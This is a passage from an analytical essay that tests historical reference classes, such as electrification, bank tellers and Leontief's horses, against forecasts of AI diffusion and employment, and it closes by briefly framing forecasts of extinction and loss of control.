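Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms decide to use the products, and organisations change the way they work. In an example from Jotwell, an online law journal, a new version of a language model is the invention and a legal research tool built on it is the product. Law firms still have to adopt the tool in large numbers, and may then have to change how they train junior lawyers or bill clients.

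Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, list a way to measure each stage and the main things that slow it down.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | Capable systems are often unreliable |
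| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

For several of their arguments, they name a cause and give examples of it in AI. *Lab vs. Life*, a step-by-step essay on their case, quotes many of these arguments. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards remembering the law, which is a small part of a lawyer's job. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to test each improvement on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous.

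These arguments don't depend on a reference class. Someone who had never heard of electricity could accept that a system will improve slowly if it has to learn in traffic. Together, the arguments are a good reason to expect a gap between what AI can do in a test and what it changes in the world.

These causes support the forecast that AI will spread slowly, but they don't establish how long the gap will be. Narayanan and Kapoor take their figure of decades from a reference class, past general-purpose technologies. They write that organisations and institutions can adapt only so fast, and that with those technologies this took decades, not years. At this point, their argument that AI is similar to those technologies is little more than the shared label "general-purpose technology".

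### What they claim and what they don't

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answered common misreadings of their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Its core, they wrote, is that a long causal chain links better AI to its effects on society. People feel the benefits and harms when a system is deployed, not when it is developed, so there are many points at which to intervene. They wrote that anyone who accepts this accepts the thesis, whatever they think about particular effects. They called it a very weak claim and said that many readers find it almost tautological.

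The claim that there is a chain is too weak to support the forecast by itself, since the chain would exist even if each link took a month. A reader can accept that claim without agreeing that AI will take decades to spread, which is a much stronger claim.

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, many people who found it disappointing became more sympathetic to the essay. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say this was a mistake. They expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving rapidly, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough would confirm or refute their view. They also don't claim that AI will stop at the level they describe. They say they don't know what comes afterwards, much as someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have thought usefully about factories but not about computers.

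They also deny sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones and putting AI with the normal ones. They say they mean only that we should treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. This makes little difference to a forecast, because anyone who estimates how long AI will take to spread from how long those technologies took is using them as a reference class, whether or not any sorting came first.

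### Why factories gained so little from electricity at first

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example. He was trying to explain why productivity was still growing slowly in the 1980s even though firms had bought many computers. David (1990) pointed out that someone in 1900 could have asked the same question about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity.

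According to History News Network, electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But David's figures, which *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats, show that only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting at the turn of the century, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. It took roughly two more decades for electric lighting to reach half of homes and for electric motors to supply half of factories' mechanical power.

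A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which turned all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and put the machines that needed the most power close to it, even if the product then had to travel back and forth. The first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with an electric one but kept everything else, and their productivity barely improved.

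The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains that small steam engines wasted too much energy to be practical, but small electric motors worked well. Owners could therefore give each group of machines its own motor instead of building around a central engine, and could spread production over a single floor in the order the work was done. This required a new building, a new layout and new habits, and until about 1910 many owners looked at the cost and chose steam again.

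Wengenroth notes in *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines* that where steam was already established, electricity could hardly compete on the cost of energy. It had a chance only if it could do something that steam could not. Early supporters thought it could revive small workshops and end the dominance of big factories. Their mistake shows how hard it was to foresee what the technology would be used for.

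The change then came fairly quickly. Devine (1983) reports that steam engines provided about 80 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery around 1900 and that electricity had overtaken steam by 1920. He also reports that electric motors provided about 78 per cent in 1929, 45 years after they were first used in a factory. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute a sharp rise in American manufacturing productivity growth after the First World War to the new kind of factory.

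So there were two delays. For a long time few factories had motors, and those that did often used them like steam engines. National statistics mix the two delays. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* partly separates them by following manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not, so some firms were evidently gaining well before the whole country had electrified.

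### Which of the delays apply to AI?

The cause test is to ask whether whatever slowed electrification will also slow AI. David (1989) wrote that the comparison between the dynamo and the computer would have many limitations if taken very literally. Forecasts about AI stretch that comparison further, from the computer to AI.

| What slowed factories | Does AI face it? |
|---|---|
| Owners had steam engines that still worked | Rarely in offices, where AI runs on existing computers; more often in factories that need robots |
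| Buildings were laid out for one central engine | The same |
| Motors cost a lot and saved little at first | Less, since a user can often start free or with a cheap subscription |
| Managers had to find out how to organise work around small motors | Yes, though AI might do some of the adapting |

Most of the physical delays don't apply to office work. A law firm does not have to move to a new building to use a language model. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the internet in the 1990s, people waited for computer prices to fall, then for faster connections, then for enough websites to make it worthwhile, and they learned gradually in the meantime. A company can now give its users a new AI capability immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor think that removing these delays has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, because the slow part is changing how people work. They may be right, but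 "slightly" is their judgement, and they have not measured the effect.

The need to reorganise work is the best candidate for a shared cause. The IMF (2025) notes that every earlier general-purpose technology required it. Steam moved workers into factories, electrification changed production lines, and information technology changed how firms handle administration. The effects of steam came only after 1830, and were slower and smaller than historians used to think.

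Computers are the most useful of these cases for forecasting the spread of AI. Their effect on productivity was slow to appear even though no one had to rebuild a factory to use them, which suggests that reorganising office work alone can take a long time. Forecasters should therefore start with computers and the internet, and use electricity mainly to illustrate the mechanism. Averaging the three, or picking the one with the best story, ignores a division that the subdivision test would reveal.

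Even this shared cause may be weaker for AI. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI could adapt itself to a job, whereas people had to redesign jobs around earlier technologies. A capable enough AI system might read a firm's manuals, follow its existing procedures and suggest better ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and that laws and professional rules don't change just because AI becomes more capable. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks.

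### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group, which includes Kokotajlo, also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development and soon far exceed human abilities. The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but according to a study the group cites, 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. A language model is so general, and in some ways so much like a person, that a lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal.

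AI Futures grants that adoption faces more barriers where firms need robots or have to refit factories, which fits the division in the table. But its own forecast requires few people to adopt AI, mainly those in AI companies, governments and armed forces. The most important use is AI research at the AI companies, which are lightly regulated, know the technology better than anyone and already use it. The group expects this research to produce systems, some time in the next two to ten years, that can get around most of the barriers, including bureaucratic ones.

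Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point, because they thought the two sides would keep talking past each other, but they did answer two of the main points. On self-improvement, they hold that the limits on powerful AI are mostly outside the system, so a better technical design won't remove them. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. On adoption, they distinguish access from use. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used AI, but this included having it type up dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

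The two figures for doctors, 76 and 12 per cent, are hard to reconcile. They come from different surveys, and "clinical decisions" can cover much more than second opinions on a diagnosis. Neither figure shows whether hospitals have reorganised. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot and otherwise works as before is roughly like the factory owner who swapped one engine for another.

Electrification also had aggressive adopters. The North Carolina manufacturers who installed motors did better than those who didn't, yet the country still took about thirty years to change over. Competition alone evidently does not make a transition quick. But a rival in 1910 had to build a factory before it could take anyone's customers, while a new firm selling legal research or software does not, so the comparison is less reassuring for slow adopters today than it might seem.

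### Can a slow change still be a new kind of change?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay from May 2026, accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about speed. It says they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it rejects their conclusion that gradual change shows AI to be the same kind of thing as electricity, because institutions can also be slow to absorb something entirely new. On this view, slow adoption is evidence about the institutions more than about AI.

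The essay also disputes the choice of reference class, because earlier technologies helped people act on their thoughts, whereas AI does some of the thinking. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* makes a similar point about the Industrial Revolution. When machines replaced muscle power, people could move to work that needed brains, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines took over that work too.

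On the spread test, this puts AI outside the range of the class on at least one feature. Whether that matters depends on the outcome being forecast. AI's ability to do some of the thinking affects how long it will take to spread only if it makes reorganisation easier or unnecessary. But that ability may matter more than anything else for what the world looks like afterwards, and the history of electric motors is little help in forecasting that, because motors did none of the thinking.

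Narayanan and Kapoor had answered part of this eight months earlier. In their guide, they separate the argument about the economy from the argument about safety, and say that a reader can accept one without the other. They have separate reasons for thinking that people can keep control of AI, such as their belief that safeguards can work even on a system whose goals are not what its makers wanted, so their case for safety does not depend on the comparison with electricity. But the essay's title encourages readers to infer safety from that comparison, and the essay presents AI as normal in all these respects together. A reader who feels reassured about control because electrification took forty years is relying on the label "normal" rather than on the argument about safety.

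*AI is Not Normal Technology* goes too far when it says that the argument from continuity, taken to its limit, would mean that no change can ever be greater than those before it. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly limit their forecast to the period they think they can foresee, and leave open what follows.

### Other episodes, other answers

The economist Paul Krugman (2026) thinks that people rely too heavily on electrification as a precedent for AI. In the free opening of *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, a post otherwise for subscribers, he calls it a good choice because it helped economists understand why computers were slow to raise productivity, but he wants to give equal weight to two other episodes. One is the great productivity boom after the Second World War, which no radical new technology drove. The other is the information technology boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly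 early. In a heading in his outline, he asks whether it lasted only ten years.

The rival-class test compares electrification with information technology. Both had a long wait before productivity rose, but the rapid growth that followed lasted much longer for electrification. A government that planned for decades of such growth from AI could get only ten years of it if AI follows information technology instead. The forecast that AI's effects will come slowly therefore holds up better in this comparison than any forecast of how large they will be.

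The post-war boom isn't a technology, so it doesn't belong in the reference class, but it is useful for checking what caused the other booms. If productivity can grow rapidly without a radical invention, then booms that follow an invention, including those of the 1920s and 1990s, may partly have other causes. Damron's comparison of individual firms helps separate these causes, because firms with and without motors went through the same boom. But the better-run firms may have been the first to electrify, so better management could explain part of any difference in productivity.

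*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) offers three more comparisons: the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were still buying it. Once everyone had electric light, output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than it had before. Dynamos and microscopes had longer-lasting effects. A microscope helps people make further discoveries, and Baily and colleagues consider whether AI will do the same a crucial open question. A forecaster who calls AI a general-purpose technology is in effect assuming that it will be like the dynamo, before anyone knows whether it will.

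The two sides also disagree about which reference class to use for the speed of adoption. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay discusses a study in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive and that their owners may have used them for more hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that computers are the wrong comparison and that AI is more like social media, search and smartphones, which took off within years. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram, Netflix and others. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that comparison because social networks are of little use until one's friends have joined, and Netflix required a subscription.

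Most of these objections are reasonable, but the two sides are partly predicting different outcomes. Smartphones are a good reference class for predicting how soon people will have a technology, but a poor one for predicting how soon firms will reorganise around it, unless someone has measured how long that took with smartphones. Narayanan makes the same distinction about the internet in his slides. Most office work now depends on the internet, but its effect on productivity has been small and took a few decades to unfold.

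### Is AI spreading faster than electricity did?

The holdout test here is whether AI has so far spread on the same schedule as earlier technologies. Kapoor made an early prediction, in *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation*, that adoption would be far slower than technical progress, but it was too imprecise for this test. People nearly always start using a technology after someone has made it, so almost any result would have fitted the prediction.

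Measured by the number of people with access, AI has spread faster than any plausible reading of the class would predict. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that ChatGPT's growth slowed after the first two months. It reached 100 million users in that time and apparently had only 200 million a year later. Even after that sharp slowdown, the number of users doubled in about a year, while the electric motor's share of factory power took roughly six years to double each time between 1899 and 1919.

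They prefer to measure how much people use AI. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. The study that compared generative AI with personal computers found that people used AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours in August 2024. It estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used AI.

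These low figures don't show that AI is behind electricity's schedule. Fifteen years after the first factory used an electric motor, motors supplied less than 5 per cent of factory power. If generative AI really took up 3.5 per cent of working hours within two years, it was well ahead, and even at 0.5 per cent it may have been. The comparison is inexact, because working hours and horsepower are different units. It also depends on the start date chosen for AI, which looks fast when counted from ChatGPT but would look very slow if counted from the first neural networks.

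The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI in two ways, and figures from the two questions should not be combined, because more firms will report using AI anywhere in the business than using it to make their products. On the same question, the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). That is quick growth, but nearly four in five firms were still not using AI almost four years after ChatGPT appeared.

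Profit comes closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor are forecasting. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect of AI on their operating profit had stayed at 37 per cent. This is roughly what David's account would lead one to expect, with more firms adopting the technology but no more of them gaining from it. The evidence is not conclusive, because competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers before the savings show up as profit, and "any effect" may be large or trivial.

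AI Futures would say that all these averages are irrelevant, since its forecast depends on a few organisations. Adoption in those organisations looks very fast. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, has written about 90 per cent of its own code. A national survey could miss this completely. It supports the view that AI companies adopt AI quickly, but the two sides disagree about whether this lets them overcome the obstacles in hospitals and courts.

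A forecast of "decades" can't fail for many years, so a nearer date would be a better test. When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be pretty much like the world in 2025. The world may already differ in how many people use AI, but perhaps not in how much AI affects profit. Both groups have taken part in efforts to agree on indicators that could help decide between their forecasts.

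## Forecasts that AI will create new jobs because earlier machines did

Many executives and commentators argue from history that people will still have work once AI has spread. The Week's *College grads are seeking their first jobs. Is AI in the way?* (June 2025) quotes Carol Stubbings of the professional services firm PwC, who said that an industrial revolution brings "more jobs created than lost". *One Million Jobs, Zero Apocalypse*, published by the American news site Townhall in September 2026, goes further. It claims that technology "always creates jobs" nobody could have imagined a generation earlier, and that all of human history fits this pattern.

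In the standard form, X is AI, K is past waves of automation (from mechanised spinning to computers), and O is "total employment was at least as high afterwards". The class does fairly well on the selection test, because someone could list the major labour-saving machines without looking at employment figures. But it has few members, and they overlap in time.

Total employment can rise in a growing population even if machines destroy jobs, so the share of people who want work and have it is a better measure of the outcome. By that measure too, two centuries of machinery have not produced permanent mass unemployment.

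Total employment can hold up even when workers suffer large losses. The Harvard Salient's *Youth Job Loss to AI is Overblown* uses telephone operators as an encouraging case. The dial telephone, introduced in the 1920s, eliminated the jobs of 4 per cent of young working women within a few years. Most of them found other work, but by the magazine's own account it tended to pay less.

### How a machine can add jobs

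The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo made the best-known similarity argument for this forecast in *Automation and new tasks* (2019). They distinguish the tasks a machine takes over from the new tasks it makes possible. Esposito and Zhang (2026) build on this account in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, with a model of AI that makes the argument's steps easy to follow.

The process starts with displacement. Suppose that a product takes 100 hours of human work (the figures here are invented). AI takes over tasks that used to need 50 of those hours, and people spend 10 hours checking the results. The product now takes 60 hours. In general, the remaining share of the work is

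1 − (1 − v)a,

where a is the share of tasks given to AI and v is the checking time as a fraction of the time those tasks used to take. Here a is 0.5 and v is 0.2, which gives 0.6.

The product should then get cheaper, and people may buy more of it. To keep all its workers, the firm would have to sell two thirds more, since 100 divided by 60 is about 1.67. Whether it can do that depends on the product. People can't eat two thirds more food just because it is cheaper, but they might well use two thirds more software. Customers who spend less on food also have more money for other things, so new jobs may appear in another industry.

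Finally, new tasks appear, and some go to people because people have a comparative advantage in them, meaning they give up less by doing that work than machines would. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. In the long run, employment depends on whether reinstatement keeps up with displacement.

Klement on Investing's *Graduating in the age of AI* goes too far in claiming that Jevons' paradox "ensures" a net gain in jobs. The paradox is that using something more efficiently can increase the total amount used, and it happens only when demand responds strongly enough. Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, is more careful in Dagens PS's *Nobelpristagaren*. He expects AI to increase both job destruction and job creation, and he wants governments to support people who have to change jobs.

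According to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*, Acemoglu expects AI to affect only about 5 per cent of jobs within ten years, a figure he calls "no more than a guesstimate". He takes an inside view, basing the forecast on what AI can do now and might do by the end of the decade, and does not draw on the historical record either.

### New kinds of work since 1940

The best evidence that reinstatement has been large comes from David Autor, an economist at MIT, and his colleagues (2024). The US Census Bureau keeps an index of the job titles people report and adds new ones as they appear. Autor's team used eight decades of these titles to estimate the share of employment in kinds of work that were not in the 1940 index. Esposito and Zhang report that this share was roughly 60 per cent of US employment in 2018, and 74 per cent among professionals.

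This is an estimate because researchers have to divide the workers in each broad occupation between its old and new titles. The results also depend on the index. For 2000, Autor's data put 11.4 per cent of work in titles added during the previous decade. Another economist, Jeffrey Lin, used a different baseline and got 4.4 per cent. For 1950 the figure is 26.7 per cent, but part of that reflects a reorganisation of the index.

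A new job title does not always mean new tasks, since a firm can rename a job or split it in two. Some of the new work would also have appeared without machines, as people got richer and older. Even so, 60 per cent is large enough to show that it is a mistake to take a fixed list of jobs, cross off those that AI can do, and treat the rest as all the work there will ever be.

The figure has less to say about the next eighty years. People filled the new jobs after 1940 because no machine could.

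### Bank tellers and the cash machine

People who doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment often cite bank tellers, an example the economist James Bessen made popular around 2015. Cash machines took over much of tellers' work, but the number of tellers in the United States did not collapse.

Bessen's explanation fits the steps above. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks competed for customers by opening more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. On these figures, every 100 branches with 2,000 tellers became 143 with about 1,860, so the new branches made up for most of the loss. Tellers also spent more time on work the machines couldn't do, such as advising customers and selling them loans.

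Banks opened more branches partly because branches had become cheaper, but also because in the 1990s the US government lifted restrictions on opening them in other states. Some of the new branches might therefore have opened even if cash machines had not existed.

The number of tellers in the country later fell from about 600,000 in the late 2000s to around 350,000 by the early 2020s, as customers began to bank on their phones and banks closed branches. The cash machine had replaced part of the teller's job and made the rest cheaper to offer, but the phone removed much of the reason to visit a branch.

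Someone who ran a holdout test on tellers in 2005 would have concluded that teller jobs could survive automation, and would have been proved wrong within a few years. Bessen's account of the earlier period can still be right, but it explains why jobs survived one machine. People who cite it as proof that jobs survive machines in general leave out the conditions it depends on.

### Splitting the class by what machines left to people

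The case of bank tellers suggests that the subdivision test should consider whether the machine left people something useful to do and whether cheaper output brought in enough extra sales to maintain employment. Single occupations are more useful for this test than whole economies, because there are more of them and their outcomes differ.

| Occupation | Tasks left to people | Extra demand | Jobs |
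|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers since 1950 | Most of the thinking | Enormous | Grew from almost none to millions |
| Bank tellers, 1988–2004 | Advice and sales | More branches | Roughly steady |
| Bank tellers since about 2010 | Fewer each year | Branches closed | Fell by about 40 per cent |
| Farm workers | Some | Little, since people eat only so much | Collapsed |
| Lift operators | None | Made no difference | Disappeared |

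The farm and programming cases come from *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, a June 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. They also report that automation eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, the lift operator. (Others, such as the telegraph operator, disappeared because nobody wanted the service any more.) This seemingly reassuring base rate is for partial automation, because machines could do only part of the job in nearly all of the 270 occupations. The lift operator's job was the only one that a machine did entirely.

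For the economy as a whole, the split is impossible because every past wave of automation left people many tasks. So the record supports Stubbings's forecast if AI also leaves people enough to do, but provides no evidence either way if it doesn't.

### Could AI do the new jobs too?

The cause test gives the same result. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites "the generality of human capability" to explain why earlier technology did not end employment. A weaver's child could become a clerk, and a clerk's child a programmer, because people can learn almost anything and each machine did only a few things. If that is why the forecast held in the past, an AI system that could also learn almost anything would remove that reason to expect it to hold again.

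In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) assumes that AI does everything better than people and that whoever does a job better ends up doing it. It follows from these assumptions that AI takes all existing jobs and any new ones that appear.

Most critics attack the first assumption, but the second is also doubtful. A firm cares about cost as well as quality. In Esposito and Zhang's model, it gives a task to AI only when the computing and the human checking together cost less than having a person do it. Suppose an hour of computing could produce either $1,000 worth of drug design or $50 worth of bookkeeping, and a person could do $20 worth of bookkeeping in the same time but no drug design. While computing is scarce, all of it should go to drug design, so the person does the bookkeeping even though AI is better at it.

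This is comparative advantage, and it is a good reply to the claim that superior machines must leave people idle. But people could have jobs and still not earn enough to live on. If computing became so plentiful that an hour cost $1, a firm could buy $50 worth of bookkeeping for that dollar. It would then pay a person who does $20 worth of bookkeeping in an hour no more than 40 cents for that hour.

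### Leontief's horses

The economist Wassily Leontief proposed a rival reference class in the early 1980s. He expected people to lose their place as the most important factor of production, much as horses lost theirs on farms when tractors arrived. This view counts horses as workers, so the class includes a case in which new technology did not create new jobs for the workers it displaced.

Up to 1900, though, a forecast that new machines would create more work for horses would have been true. Railways replaced the stagecoach, but they also brought far more goods and passengers to stations, and horses had to carry them the rest of the way. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. By 1960 there were about 3 million. Engines had become good enough to do the hauling and ploughing that earlier machines had left to horses,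 and horses had no other kind of work to move into.

Leontief chose horses knowing what had happened to them, and a class with one member has no useful base rate. The comparison therefore fails the selection test and can't support a forecast that people will become unemployable. It does show that machines can raise the demand for a kind of worker for a long time, and that this growth may end abruptly when a new machine does the remaining tasks more cheaply. Demand for horses grew for sixty years with no sign that it would collapse.

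Horses provided little except muscle power. People also have judgement, language and skilled hands, so a machine has to match far more before it leaves them with nothing to do. People can also retrain. For every machine so far, these are strong reasons not to compare people with horses. They get weaker as AI acquires the same abilities, so they are another version of the question about generality.

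AI can't erode people's ownership and votes just by becoming more capable. Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own machines and live on the income, and those who own nothing can vote for taxes that fund payments to them or for laws that reserve certain work for humans. People may also prefer a human nurse, priest or athlete. The blogger theahura accepts that a taste for human-made things will last but expects it to remain a tiny part of the economy.

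People also still exist after they lose their work, whereas owners bred fewer horses once the animals cost more to feed than they earned. The fall in the number of horses from 21 million to 3 million is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to people. These are good reasons to expect that people would avoid the fate of horses even if there were little paid work, but they don't show that there would be plenty of it, which is what the original forecast claims.

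### Software engineers

Programming is the best place to look for early signs of AI's effect on jobs, since AI is very good at it and programmers have adopted it quickly. In their June essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and taking responsibility for what goes out to users. AI has reduced the work of writing code. They think people will keep doing the other two parts, and expect that cheaper software could increase demand for engineers.

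One study followed 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents increased the number of lines written about eightfold, but releases rose by only 30 per cent, as one would expect if writing code had never been the main bottleneck. Another study, by economists at the US Federal Reserve, found that the number of software engineers is still growing, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than it would have without AI.

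When the payments company Block dismissed 4,000 people in February 2026, its founder attributed the cuts to AI. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Since 2025, New York State has asked companies that announce large layoffs to tick a box if AI was a reason. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked it. Companies seem to blame AI more readily in public than on an official form, though some may have had their own reasons for leaving the box empty.

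All this is decent evidence that AI had not replaced software engineers by mid-2026, but the "won't" in the essay's title needs a separate argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, people move up to harder ones, and that this can continue without limit because software keeps getting more complex. Theahura's proof makes the opposite assumption, that AI follows people into every new task. The history of programming fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but for most of that history no AI system was taking over the harder tasks as programmers moved up to them.

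Progress in AI is less likely to undermine their other argument. Even if machines could check and approve their own work, societies could use liability law and regulation to keep people accountable for it, an option horses did not have. But this argument is a prediction about politics, and firms that compete on cost would have a reason to resist such rules.

### What the 2026 employment studies found

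The most detailed study of the wider labour market is the August 2026 update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

The sample showed no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment rose by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed occupations. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations, while it grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If it had grown as fast in the two most exposed groups, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 they started with, instead of 89, a shortfall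 of 19 per cent. The same calculation a year earlier gave a shortfall of 15 per cent.

Firms did this by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with tasks. High interest rates alone can't easily explain this pattern, which is the study's best evidence that AI is involved.

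Brynjolfsson and colleagues still call their findings descriptive. Employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI had already moved apart at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In one comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell 18 percentage points behind that of the least exposed, but only 9 once the researchers adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation who had been to college. The smaller gap could mean that something other than AI is hurting graduates, or that AI is best at what colleges teach.

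Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, using the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. Unemployment in this group rises every summer as students leave college, so they compared it with the previous four summers, with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. They found no significant increase on any comparison. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking for one did not change this result. The rate was 7.3 per cent, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*, higher than a year before but within the normal range.

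Both studies could be right if AI is changing which jobs young people get more than whether they get one. For example, a graduate who hoped to be a programmer and now works in a hotel is missing from Brynjolfsson's exposed occupations, but Fairlie and Wu count her as employed. A household survey might also miss a small effect because it includes far fewer young graduates than a payroll company's records do.

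Weak hiring has other possible causes. Conversable Economist's *the job market for recent college graduates* (2026) mentions remote work, which makes beginners harder to supervise, and the schooling they missed during the pandemic. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment was higher in occupations where people can work from home. Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young workers without degrees, who are less exposed to AI.

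NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 firms. Those that spent the most on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 per cent in the two years after adopting it, which is a good reason not to assume that firms using AI must be cutting jobs. But the AI may not have caused the hiring, because a firm that is doing well can afford both more software and more staff.

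Townhall's headline figure is weaker than any of these. It compares The Economist's estimate of about a million American jobs created by AI with about 200,000 layoffs attributed to AI. The Western Journal's *It's Not All Doom and Gloom* notes that the two numbers are not comparable. The first is mostly growth above trend in certain occupations and in the industries that build data centres, and The Economist cautioned that AI did not create all of those jobs. The second counts announced layoffs. If firms respond to AI mainly by not hiring, as the payroll data suggest, most of the lost jobs appear in neither figure.

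### Why the early data fit both classes

Even if the young workers' shortfall is real and AI caused it, that would not show that people will be replaced as horses were, because early losses are also consistent with the reference class of past automation. Esposito and Zhang argue that job losses appear in payroll statistics promptly and job creation appears late, since new products and new firms take time to grow. In the computing era, American firms that existed before 1978 had lost 5.7 million jobs by 1998, while firms founded later employed 45.7 million people. Computers explain only part of this, because new firms replace old ones in any period. Industries more exposed to automation had lost jobs at their older firms by 1982. The matching gains at newer firms came later, and the estimate of those gains is too imprecise to rely on.

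The opposite result would be just as ambiguous. Esposito and Zhang found no link between exposure to language models and job creation or loss at American workplaces up to early 2026. Their model predicts this, because firms have adopted AI gradually. In the model, a sudden improvement cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent at once, but the same improvement spread over seven years cuts them by only a quarter of a per cent before they recover. They acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on employment. Steady employment also wouldn't rule out Leontief's comparison, since horses and bank tellers both did well for decades before they declined.

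One could choose between the classes by looking at who does the work that did not exist before AI. If firms invent new tasks and keep hiring people for them even when AI systems could be trained to do them, reinstatement is still happening. If AI does most new tasks from the start, the record since 1940 no longer applies. Pay matters too, because comparative advantage can keep people in work while their wages fall towards the cost of computing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have so far found the change in employment and not in base pay, though their measure leaves out bonuses and shares.

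## Forecasts of human extinction or AI takeover

Forecasts that AI will or won't kill everyone or take control of the world often rest on a comparison, as Leontief's did when he compared people with horses to predict what machines would do to their jobs. Sceptics argue that nothing has ever wiped humanity out, so the chance that AI will do so must be tiny. Others note that humans pushed gorillas into a few shrinking forests and that Europeans conquered the Americas, and conclude that anything more capable than people will do the same to us.

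The two arguments are about different outcomes, so they don't contradict each other. Gorillas and the descendants of the Aztecs still exist, but they lost control over their own future. Humanity could lose control in the same way and survive. Its long record of survival is no evidence against such a loss of control, because human societies have lost control to other humans many times.

### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

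In the standard form, the sceptics' X is the coming year, K is all the years since our species appeared, and O is "humanity survived". The base rate of extinction in this class is zero. The longer the record, the stronger the evidence that the yearly risk is low.
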